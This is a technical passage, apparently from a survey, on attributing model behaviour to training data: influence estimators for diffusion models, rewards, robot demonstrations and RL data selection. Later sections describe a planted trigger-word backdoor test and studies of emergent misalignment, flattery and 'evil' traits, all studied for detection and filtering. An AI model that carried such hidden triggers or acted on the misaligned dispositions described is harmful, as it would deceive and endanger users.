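Suppose generation has reached the noisy picture x_t. Continuing from there many times with fresh random noise gives a range of finished pictures, with a distribution written p(·|x_t). At step T, this is everything the model can generate, and at step 0 it is the one finished picture. The measurement φ_t is a number that describes this distribution, such as an approximation of how likely the model is to generate particular pictures from it. To avoid running all the remaining steps, one can estimate the average finished picture in a single step:

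x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

To find the steps that matter for a feature, one measures the share of pictures finished from each step that contain it. In one CIFAR-10 example, a classifier's probability that the finished picture shows a horse rose rapidly from about step 650 to step 500. Around step 575, horses began to appear among the training images that most supported the picture. After about step 500, when the finished picture was almost certain to show a horse, horses also appeared among the images that counted most strongly against it, probably because they pushed the model towards a different horse.

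A training image can therefore support a picture early in the process and oppose it later. A loss averaged over all steps adds these effects, and they may cancel. A φ for a single step measures them separately and requires only one backward pass through the network.

Journey TRAK's low scores in the table above are weak evidence of how well it performs its intended task. Zheng and colleagues expected low scores because the method is designed to explain noisy intermediate images, while the benchmark tests how well it predicts the loss on the finished image.

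### One concept in a picture

Steps separate features only if the features form at different times. A second approach is to put the feature into φ. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) considers a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu. The character's owner wants to know which training images taught the model to draw Pikachu, but TRAK, applied to the whole picture, mostly finds pencil drawings of other things. The same problem arises with a text's exact wording, where a document can rank high for its style alone.

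Concept-TRAK starts from the probability that a concept c appears in a picture, averaged over a set of pictures:

φ = average over pictures x of p(c | x)

Attribution is local when the set is a single generated picture and global when it is everything the model generates for a prompt. For the concept "dog" in a picture of a bulldog-like dog, local attribution finds images that look like bulldogs, while global attribution looks for the images from which the model learned about dogs in general. The owner of a character who objects to one picture needs local attribution, while someone who wants to know how a model learned to draw unsafe content needs global attribution.

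This probability has no convenient gradient, so the method uses a direction instead. It runs the noise predictor on the same noisy picture with two prompts, "pencil drawing of Pikachu" (c) and "pencil drawing" (c₋), and subtracts the predictions. Up to a constant, the gradient is

∇φ ∝ average of [ε_θ(x_t; c) − ε_θ(x_t; c₋)]ᵀ ∇ε_θ(x_t; c)

Suppose the two predictions for a pair of pixels are (0.9, −0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The difference is (0, −0.5), so a training image matters only for its effect on the second pixel. Whatever the prompts have in common, such as the pencil style, mostly cancels, as it does in a contrast between two sentences. Someone still has to choose the second prompt, and the concept has to be nameable in a prompt, though the paper also describes an extension to concepts without a name.

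Like D-TRAK, Concept-TRAK also changes the training side. It replaces each training image's usual loss with one that pushes the model's estimate of the finished picture towards that image. It computes the noise from the image instead of drawing it at random, and rescales the gradients so that no group of steps dominates. The score therefore measures only how well two directions of change agree.

Park and colleagues report that the method clearly beat earlier ones on two benchmarks they built, one with synthetic images and one with photographs of faces. The advantage was largest for pictures that combined concepts in ways absent from the training data. The method also did significantly better on AbC, an established benchmark that tests whether a method retrieves the right training images for a text-to-image model. Retrieval is a weaker test of influence than retraining, since a search for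 pictures of Pikachu would also find many of the right images. A more direct test would remove the top-ranked images, retrain, and count how often the model still draws Pikachu when prompted to.

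## Accuracy, judge scores and rewards

The share of a generator's pictures that show Pikachu comes from counting, so it has no gradient that an influence function can use. The same is true of many other measures people ultimately care about, such as a classifier's accuracy, a judge's score for an essay or a robot's success rate.

Accuracy on a yes-or-no question jumps from 0 to 1 when the log-odds margin for the correct answer crosses 0. It has no slope at the jump and is flat everywhere else. Suppose a model answers correctly with a margin of 0.3. A training example that moves the margin to 0.2 or 0.4 doesn't change accuracy, so the slope is zero. With accuracy as φ, the influence formula therefore gives every training example a score of zero, even if removing ten of them together would flip the answer. Averaging over a thousand questions makes the jumps smaller, but accuracy stays flat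 between them.

Judge scores have a different problem. A judge scores a finished text, say 8 out of 10, and the model's parameters affect that score only through the text. Even if the judge is a differentiable neural network, gradients can't pass from the score back to the parameters, because the model writes the text by picking discrete tokens. If the reward comes from the physical world, such as whether a robot's knot held, there is no formula to differentiate.

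Researchers avoid this problem by replacing the metric with a smooth quantity, differentiating the metric's average over sampled outputs, or retraining many models and measuring the metric on each.

### Replacing the metric with a loss or a margin

A loss or margin takes the least work, but it can improve while the metric stays the same or even gets worse. Suppose a model gives the right answers to two yes-or-no questions probabilities of 0.90 and 0.51, so it gets both right. A training example that moves these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.49 lowers the total loss from 0.78 to 0.72, so it counts as helpful when φ is the loss. But accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Switching to the margin wouldn't help, because the sum of the two log-odds margins also rises. The logistic margin loss wouldn't help either, because with only two answers it is the same as the ordinary loss.

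The gap can be much wider when a model acts in many steps. In imitation learning, a robot learns to copy the actions in human demonstrations, and its training loss measures how closely it copies each one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues argue in *CUPID* (2025) that this loss is a poor guide to whether the robot completes a task. Success depends on a long sequence of actions. In situations the robot reaches through its own actions, there is no demonstrator to supply the correct next action, so a test loss can't be computed.

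### Averaging over sampled outputs

In the two-question example, accuracy fell because the model always gave its most likely answer. If it samples its answers instead, its expected accuracy is the average probability of the right answers, which changes smoothly. The training example raises this expected accuracy from 70.5% to 74%.

The same idea works for any score. Let r(y) be the score of a completion y, whether it comes from a judge, a person or a test of correctness, and let φ be the average score over the completions the model could write for a prompt:

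φ = Σ p(y) r(y)

The score of a given text doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so only p(y) contributes to the gradient. Using ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y),

∇φ = Σ r(y) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own completions, so we can estimate it by sampling them. This is the score-function estimator, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits it to Williams (1992) and presents it as a loss that weights each sample by its reward.

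The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples, so subtracting a constant b, called the baseline, from every score leaves the true average unchanged. With N sampled completions, the estimate is

∇φ ≈ (1/N) Σ (r(yᵢ) − b) ∇log p(yᵢ)

Suppose a judge gives four completions of one prompt 9, 8, 1 and 2. Subtracting their mean of 5 as the baseline gives weights of 4, 3, −4 and −3. A training document's influence score is the average of its scores on the four log-probabilities, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. The next table compares three made-up documents.

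| Document | Change in log p of the four completions | Score with weights 9, 8, 1, 2 | Score with weights 4, 3, −4, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| S | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| T | 0, 0, −0.6, 0 | −0.15 | 0.6 |

R makes the good completions more likely and the bad ones less likely, and both versions give it the same attribution score. S raises the probability of all four sampled completions equally, at the expense of unsampled ones. Without the baseline, S ranks first because those four happened to be sampled. T makes the worst completion less likely, which should raise the average score, but with raw weights this lowers T's attribution score because even the worst completion's score is positive.

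Using the mean of the same samples as the baseline scales the estimate by (N−1)/N on average. The leave-one-out version avoids this by comparing each sample with the mean of the others, and *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) describes it as unbiased. Here it gives weights of 5.33, 4, −5.33 and −4, which are the centred weights multiplied by 4/3, so the ranking stays the same. If φ covers many prompts, each prompt needs its own baseline. A single shared baseline adds noise by giving every answer to an easy prompt a positive weight and every answer to a hard one a negative weight.

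As with a contrast, one can combine the gradients before applying H⁻¹, so a thousand completions still need only one pass over the training data.

### How many samples the estimator needs

The baseline doesn't change the value the estimator converges to, but it greatly affects how fast it converges. Suppose the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a judge scores A 9 and the other two 8. Per unit of weight, a training example that raises the logit of A by 1 raises the average judge score by 0.24, to first order.

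Without a baseline, each sample contributes 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 if the answer is A and 8 × (−0.6) = −4.8 if it isn't. The average is 0.24, but the standard deviation is 4.1. With the true mean, 8.6, as the baseline, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. The average is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 0.098. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average takes about 29,400 samples without the baseline and 17 with it.

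Long completions are noisier than this. The judge gives one score to the whole text, so all 200 tokens of an answer get the same weight even if only three of them affected the score. Ranking a large training set is also harder than estimating one effect. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.1, and a million irrelevant documents have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of their scores would be nearly 0.5 by chance, so a document with a real effect of 0.3 wouldn't stand out. Reducing that highest score to 0.15 would take about ten times as many samples.

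The precision needed depends on the use. Removing the worst third of a dataset only requires most of the bad examples to rank below most of the good ones, but identifying the single document behind a behaviour requires far more samples.

### Which model should write the samples

The derivation assumes that the samples come from the model being explained. If they come from another model q, each sample needs the additional weight p(y)/q(y), and q must be able to produce every text that the explained model can produce (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026).

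The weights correct the average but can make the estimate much noisier. If the explained model gives every token of a 100-token text 5% more probability than the other model does, the text's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, so a few samples can decide the ranking. Leaving out the weights keeps the estimate stable, but φ becomes the log-probability of the other model's good answers minus that of its bad ones, weighted by their scores. Changing the baseline b then changes the ranking even with unlimited samples, because the gradients of log p don't average to zero over another model's samples.

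The choice of which model to sample from matters most when fine-tuning introduced the behaviour. If the base model never shows the behaviour, every sample from it gets the same score, so every centred weight is zero and no training example gets any credit. Samples from the fine-tuned model are suited to finding which data caused the behaviour.

### Measuring the metric on retrained models

Datamodels work with any metric, but scoring individual training examples this way takes too many retrained models. Grouping the data makes it affordable.

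Suppose a fine-tuning set has 20 sources, and each source goes into a random half of the runs. If the metric varies by 1 point between runs on the same data, M runs estimate the effect of each source with a standard error of about 2/√M points. With 64 runs that is 0.25 points, enough to detect a source that changes the metric by half a point or more. This takes 64 fine-tuning runs, plus the judge's time to grade outputs from every model. The method can identify which sources matter, but not which documents within them do. It also assumes that the effects of the sources are additive.

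This is the only one of the three routes that measures the metric itself on changed training data. The other two predict it, and checking those predictions usually still requires a few retraining runs.

### Ranking robot demonstrations

Agia and colleagues used the score-function estimator to rank demonstrations for robots. A trained robot attempted a task many times, and they recorded the result of each attempt, called a rollout, as +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in a rollout, they estimated how much each demonstration had raised the log-probability of that action. They added these influences over the rollout and multiplied the sum by the rollout's result. A demonstration's score is the average of these products over all rollouts, so it estimates how much the demonstration raises the expected result.

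In simulation, Agia and colleagues used 100 rollouts to score demonstrations of three tasks from several people of differing skill. An existing method that selects for quality picked better demonstrations according to the benchmark's labels, but robots trained on Agia and colleagues' selection performed as well as or better than robots trained on that method's selection. On the hardest task, which needs two arms, a policy trained on fewer than 100 of the 300 demonstrations beat a published policy trained on all of them, although that result used a version that also scored quality. On another task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse.

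They also tested three tasks on a real robot arm, with 25 rollouts for scoring and 25 for testing.

- In a knot-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, selecting data by influence improved the success rate by 38% on average.
- In a second task, the robot had to get a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third picked it up. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked reliably, and the original robot failed every time. After selection by influence, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.
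- In a third, the robot pulled a book from a shelf and had learned to link a white background with pulling horizontally, which knocks over any book stacked on top. Selection raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

With 25 attempts, the 95% interval is roughly 27% to 63% for the 44% result and 65% to 94% for the 84% result, so the last gain is unlikely to be chance. The measures of demonstration quality did badly on the bin and the book because they favoured the sliding and horizontal pulling demonstrations, which are smoother and more uniform but caused the failures.

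The method found the right demonstrations for the bin, which is puzzling in theory. When every rollout fails, every weight is −1, so the estimate is minus the average gradient of the log-probability of the robot's own actions. That average tends to zero, and subtracting the mean result as a baseline would make every score exactly zero. The method may have worked because the robot's policy was a diffusion model, whose log-probability is as hard to compute as an image generator's. The gradient of a substitute for it need not average to zero. The score may then have measured which demonstrations led to the actions the robot took, with a minus sign because those actions failed. This would be a useful ranking, but it isn't an estimate of the effect on expected success.

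Agia and colleagues found that the rankings settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. They warn that scores from few rollouts can be very noisy, and that calculating scores takes about as much computation as training the robot.

### Rewards in online reinforcement learning

Imitation learning uses fixed demonstrations, whereas online reinforcement learning collects training data with the model itself, trains the model on that data, and then collects more with the updated model. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) studied attribution for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that alternates between collecting data and learning from it.

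They consider the expected total reward the ideal φ for asking which experience helps the model learn, but see two obstacles to using it directly. The situations on which to measure it change whenever the model changes, and raw rewards are so variable that the scores would be mostly noise. They therefore fix a reference model and use

φ(θ) = average over situations s and actions a from the reference model of Â(s, a) · log p_θ(a | s)

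Here Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the reference model's average action in that situation. It plays the role of the centred score. At the reference model's own parameters, the gradient of this φ is the score-function estimator with a separate baseline for each situation. At other parameters it is only an approximation. Hu and colleagues use the model at the start of each round as the reference and reuse that round's data, so they collect no extra data.

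They then scored each record (one action in one situation) with a TracIn sum over the round. In FrozenLake, a small grid-crossing game, the most harmful records had wrong advantage estimates. The researchers replayed the game many times from the same positions to get better estimates. For many harmful records, the new estimates had the opposite sign, so training had reinforced bad moves and discouraged good ones.

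Because φ is built from the same advantage estimates, the scores can reveal a wrong estimate only when most of the others are right. If the estimates were wrong throughout, φ would point in the wrong direction and the good records would look harmful.

Scoring within one round ignores a record's later effects. Removing a record changes the next parameters and therefore every later update. It also changes what the model does in the next round, and so what data it collects. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead target the effect of removing one use of a record and then replaying the rest of training with newly collected data. In a simulated landing task, they found records that looked harmful over one round but helped in the long run.

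Their estimator tracks a small change in the parameters through each later update, which multiplies the change by a matrix that depends on the curvature of the loss. They use the score-function trick again for the data collected later, because the probability of collecting a given record also depends on the parameters.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on two simulated robots over two rounds, collecting new data in each retraining run. The LDS was 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn and slightly below zero for random scores. Leaving out the effect on later data collection barely changed either figure, but two rounds are a weak test of that effect because only the second round's data can be affected. They also prove a bound on the effect, but the bound assumes learning rates that shrink over time, and they say the effect may be larger in other settings.

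The correlations are low, but the scores were still useful for filtering. Liu and colleagues trained for up to five rounds, removed the records with the worst scores, then went back to the model from the start of those rounds and retrained it on the rest. Across six tasks, this matched the performance of ordinary PPO with 45% to 75% as much data, compared with 53% to 86% for filtering one round at a time, as Hu and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues' method took slightly longer than ordinary PPO on two of the tasks because it trains twice. It was more than three times as fast as ordinary training at teaching a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text.

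### Choosing training data for language models

Earlier work on language models used a loss instead of a reward. *LESS* (2024) chooses fine-tuning examples by their first-order influence on the loss on held-out examples of the target task. This requires good answers to the held-out examples, which exist for many tasks.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics needs only a way to check the final answer. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the average correctness of sampled solutions as φ. Training also maximises correctness, so the gradients for training and validation problems have the same form. The influence of a training problem on a validation problem is the dot product of their gradients, rescaled to a cosine.

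Sampling takes most of the computing time. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, generating solutions for one batch took 320 seconds, while the training computation took 36. Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled solutions once, from the base model, and reweighted each token by the ratio of the current model's probability to the base model's. They found that this approximates the true gradient "to a certain extent" and did not analyse the error. If the base model solves a problem every time or never, the problem's centred scores are all zero and it has no gradient. After they left out such problems, about 19,000 of 47,000 remained to score.

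At the start of each phase, Zhu and colleagues picked the 10% of problems with the most influence on the validation set. The model needed 2.66 times fewer steps than with the full data, and about half the time including selection. Final accuracy differed much less, averaging 70.3% on the two target benchmarks after 1,000 steps, compared with 69.4% for the full data. When accuracy has almost stopped rising, a one-point gap can correspond to a large speed-up. The validation problems also came from the test sets, which may inflate the results on the target benchmarks. But accuracy was also higher on the benchmarks they had not targeted, at 29.6% compared with 27.1%.

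Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, return to a smooth substitute, using the loss on human-preferred solutions to validation problems as φ. Before each update, they discard the model's sampled solutions whose gradients point away from lowering that loss, and weight the rest in proportion to their scores. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found a significant improvement in 36 of 45 settings. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest model's majority-vote accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 48.6% for ordinary PPO. Discarding a random half of the solutions did worse.

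Here the difference between the substitute and the reward seems to help. The reward depends on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty steps still gets the full reward. Among solutions with correct answers, another model judged the reasoning faulty more often in those the method discarded than in those it kept.

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) applies the influence formula to any validation objective φ that has a gradient. *INFUSER* (2026) instead trains a model to write practice questions, using each question's influence as the reward.

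### Planted behaviour as a test

These gains show that influence scores can pick useful training data, but not that they can identify the cause of a particular behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether they can by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". A short round of supervised training on ten examples introduced the link. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the sampled answers could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT".

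The answers that received the bonus caused the planted word to appear, so attribution should find them. Nautiyal confirmed their effect in a closely matched earlier set-up by retraining without them. The share of 20 test prompts that triggered the word fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing the same number of random answers did not change it. That share is the metric itself. For attribution, φ was a smooth substitute, the log-probability of the planted word.

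The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the group produces no gradient. The bonus created differences within groups, so the steps with large gradients were mostly the steps with bonuses. A method could therefore find the right steps from gradient size alone, without using any information about the behaviour.

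The next table shows results for three runs that differed only in random seed. Precision is the share of bonus answers among the highest-ranked answers. The single-answer figures give the probability that an answer with the planted word ranks above one without it from the same group, after correcting for the answers' fluency. Chance for these figures is 0.5.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
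|---|---|---|---|
| Precision over all steps, gradient similarity | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Precision over all steps, gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Precision over all steps, chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Precision within the trained steps, gradient similarity | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Precision within the trained steps, chance | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
| Single answers, gradient similarity | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
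| Single answers, gradient size only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Share of test prompts that trigger the word | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Over all steps, gradient similarity looks more than four times better than chance, but the size of the gradient, which doesn't use φ, does about as well. Within the steps that had a gradient, neither could beat chance by much, because Nautiyal stored only one gradient per step, shared by all the answers in that step.

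The training logs had not kept the text of the answers, so he then sampled new ones and computed a gradient for each. He had to correct for fluency because, by then, the model used the planted word in 82% to 93% of its answers. An answer without the word was unusual, so the model's own log-probability for an answer predicted whether the word was there at least as well as any gradient method did. After the correction, similarity and size each worked on two seeds, but only seed 2 worked for both. Sampling new answers from the seed 1 model changed its figure for similarity from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. The strength of the behaviour also varied, from 0.40 to 1.00 under identical settings.

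The study covers one small model, one algorithm and one artificial word. The gradient-size confound comes from how GRPO normalises rewards and may differ in other algorithms. But if a test of attribution in reinforcement learning reports a single run, or has no comparison with gradient size, such an effect could easily look like success.

The choice of φ did make a consistent difference at the token level. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the planted word with two versions of φ that differed only in the context of the word they scored. When φ scored the word where it occurred in the model's own answers, the cosine similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 for the three seeds. When φ scored the word at the start of a reply, where he had added it artificially, the similarity was −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11.

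## Dispositions measured over many prompts

A nonsense word planted in training is easy to spot in any answer, but flattery and harmful advice look different in every answer, and one answer rarely shows whether the model tends towards them. For example, a model that praises a bad poem may tend to flatter, or it may only have learned from poetry forums that people praise each other's poems.

Suppose document V raises the rate of flattery by 20 percentage points when users ask for feedback on a poem and changes nothing else. Document W raises it by 8 points for poems, business plans, proofs and political opinions alike. If φ is the rate of flattery about poems, V scores 20 and W scores 8. If φ is the average rate over all four kinds of request, V scores 5 and W scores 8. W is more relevant to explaining why the model flatters people in general.

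A measurement of a disposition therefore averages over prompts as well as over the answers to each prompt:

φ = c₁s₁(θ) + c₂s₂(θ) + … + c_K s_K(θ)

Here s_k is the average score of the completions the model could write for prompt k, and c_k is the weight of that prompt. The averages over grammatical pairs have the same form, but each pair came with a right and a wrong sentence, and a trait has no such answer key. The user has to choose:

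- which prompts to include, such as questions written to bring out the trait, ordinary user requests, or prompts on which the model has already misbehaved
- how much each prompt and each completion counts
- whether to read the trait from the text, with a judge or the log-probability of sample answers, or from the model's internal activations

### Which prompts decide the ranking

An equally weighted average of probabilities gives more influence to prompts where the probability is near 0.5, because the gradient of a probability p is p(1−p) times the gradient of its log-odds. Suppose three prompts elicit a trait with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.02, and a training example raises the log-odds by 0.1 on each. The probabilities rise by about 0.025, 0.009 and 0.002, so the first prompt contributes most of the score.

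Measuring rare behaviour also takes many samples. If a trait appears in 2% of completions, a set of ten completions will contain no instance of it 82% of the time, and the prompt then adds almost nothing to the gradient.

Research on emergent misalignment shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average activations of the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts nearer that average tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average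 rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness, compared with −0.07 for the models without fine-tuning.

The measured trait will therefore be much stronger when averaged over prompts close to the fine-tuning data than over distant ones. Both averages are valid, but they measure the model's behavior on different kinds of prompts.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Li and colleagues made 200 variants of eight standard questions by appending a few random tokens, then sampled 30 answers to each. On a judge's 100-point scale of harmfulness, the spread between variants of the same question averaged 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. A φ based on one phrasing of each question could pick up the quirks of that phrasing, so it is safer to average over several.

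### Bad advice scored by a judge

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with bad advice about cars and education. They then asked each model 44 questions unrelated to the training topic, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out a pan of burning oil.

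For each question, they sampled ten completions, and another language model scored each one from 0 to 9 on how well it fitted human values. They counted scores below 3 as misaligned. The judge rated more than 95% of the answers from before fine-tuning as aligned.

For φ, they used the score-function estimator, with each question's mean judge score as its baseline. Separate baselines mattered because questions about safety drew misaligned answers far more often than questions about the model's opinions. With a single baseline, training examples that only made the model more likely to talk about emergencies could have ranked high.

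They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, removed 20% of them, and trained 12 new models for each condition, with different starting parameters and data orders. The table gives approximate rates of misaligned answers for career advice.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
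| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

With 440 answers per model, a rate near 45% has a standard error of about 2.4 points from sampling alone. Averaging over 12 models reduces this to 0.7 points. Changes of 5 and 10 points are well above that.

The rise after removing the least influential examples is the more surprising result, since those examples are also bad advice. Paulo and colleagues found that training on them alone still produced a misaligned model, though a less misaligned one. One of the least influential answers recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post at random and hope for the best. Mildly bad advice seems to dilute the effect of the rest.

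Selecting data produced larger differences than removing it. Models trained on the most influential tenth of the data had a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of models trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points below. In between, the rate mostly fell as influence fell, so the scores order the whole dataset, not only the extremes.

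### Harmfulness and influence

WildGuard, the text-safety classifier, classified all the bad advice as harmful, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence. This ranking was somewhat informative, but less so than ranking by influence. They caution that the classifier's probabilities were not calibrated for the task and that a better harmfulness baseline may exist.

An easier test for WildGuard mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 (the probability that a random bad example ranks above a random good one), while EK-FAC's AUC was only 0.9171. Yet removing the top 20% of examples ranked by EK-FAC lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%. Some examples of bad advice contribute more to misalignment than others, so a classifier can label every example correctly and still select the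 less influential ones.

Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and user vulnerability. Influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but the correlation was moderate, and choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

### New questions and other models

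The questions that define φ are also the test questions, so the scores could be overfitted to them. Paulo and colleagues recomputed the scores from 22 and 36 of the 44 questions and got nearly the same results. This is reassuring but not a clean test, because they still evaluated the models on all 44. In a better test, they computed scores from a single group of questions, such as those about the model's opinions. These scores predicted misalignment on the other groups almost as well as scores computed from those groups.

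The scores transferred less well between models. The rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Two training runs of the same model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

Filtering OLMo's training data using scores from Qwen or Llama models changed misalignment in the right direction, but usually by less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Fine-tuning Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B instead gave the same pattern. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families. A developer therefore can't rely on reusing one model's list of the most influential examples for the next model.

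### Measuring a trait by its direction

A judge reads the model's text. *Concept Influence* reads the trait from the activations, the numbers that a layer of the network passes to the next one. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction v in the space of these numbers. For an "evil" direction, one can run a model with a system prompt that tells it to be evil and with one that tells it to be kind, and subtract the average activations. The measurement is then the activation along v:

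φ(θ) = vᵀ a(x; θ)

Here a(x; θ) is the activation at the chosen layer when the model processes the test input x. Write J(x) for the matrix of derivatives of these activations with respect to the parameters. The chain rule gives ∇φ = J(x)ᵀv, and the influence of a training example z is

score(z) = −vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The paper derives two cheaper methods from this formula. It leaves out the minus signs, which the following steps include.

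1. Replace the curvature matrix H with the identity matrix.
2. Write the training gradient through the same layer, as ∇ℓ(z) = J(z)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The score becomes −vᵀMg, with M = J(x)J(z)ᵀ.
3. Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves −vᵀg.
4. Training pushes the activations along −g. Approximate this push by the difference between the activations for the training answer y and those for the answer y′ that the model would have written itself. The score is now vᵀ[a(z, y) − a(z, y′)], a method called Projection Difference.
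5. Leave out the model's own answer, so that the score is vᵀa(z, y). This is Vector Filter.

In the full method, v doesn't depend on the test input x, but the score still does through J(x), so the user still has to choose prompts. The researchers had the fine-tuned model answer the evaluation prompts and averaged the gradients for the five answers that a judge scored highest for the trait. Step 3 removes the test input, which also removes any information about which prompts the training example affects.

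M describes how far a parameter change caused by training on z moves the activations on x. Replacing it with the identity assumes that every example affects every prompt equally. The next table replaces M with a single number called overlap and uses made-up activations.

| Example | Model's own answer along v | Training answer along v | Overlap with the test prompt | Vector Filter | Projection Difference | Difference × overlap |
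|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Vector Filter ranks example 3 last, while the score that includes the overlap ranks it first. Example 2 looks harmful, but the model already answers that way, so training on it changes the model little. Example 1 changes the model a lot but hardly affects its behavior on the test prompt.

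Parameters in layers after the chosen one can't change its activations, so the full method's score ignores how a training example changes those layers.

### Filtering by direction

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples for "evil" and for sycophancy, filtered the data, retrained the models and had a judge score the trait.

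*Concept Influence* beat ordinary influence functions in every setting. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was the best of the four methods on all the datasets for "evil", but Projection Difference was best for sycophancy on the opinions and medical advice datasets. The methods that need little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but on the maths mistakes dataset Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. A wrong sum presumably doesn't activate an "evil" direction, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model worse.

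The comparison with influence functions was uneven because their φ was the log-probability of the five most evil answers, with nothing subtracted. Much of the score could therefore come from the answers' topics and phrasing. In one of these answers, about taking revenge, the model also mentions identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions favoured training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while *Concept Influence* favoured data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Centred weights like those of Paulo and colleagues would have removed some of the irrelevant content from the baseline, so the experiment doesn't show that a direction is better than a well-built average over text.

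Only Vector Filter is about 20 times faster than *Concept Influence* and influence functions. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while Projection Difference took 142, *Concept Influence* 1,170 and influence functions 1,161. The last two times exclude preparing H⁻¹.

The researchers also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a benchmark score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Even the full dataset did little harm, so the more useful finding may be that 5% of it was enough to reach the same benchmark score.

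An earlier study of images used a direction in a similar way, with a less encouraging result. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to detect snakes from a classifier's internal activations. They applied TRAK to the probe's predictions and averaged the scores over validation images. Removing the 10,000 highest-scoring training images and retraining left the probe's accuracy unchanged.

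Konz and colleagues conclude that the snake concept comes from many images rather than a few. But they trained a new probe on each retrained network, using the original snake pictures, so they tested only whether some direction still separated snakes from other things, not whether the network had become worse at representing snakes along the old direction. Their other concept, a sharp change between fine and coarse texture, had only 20 validation images.

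### An unplanned behaviour in preference data

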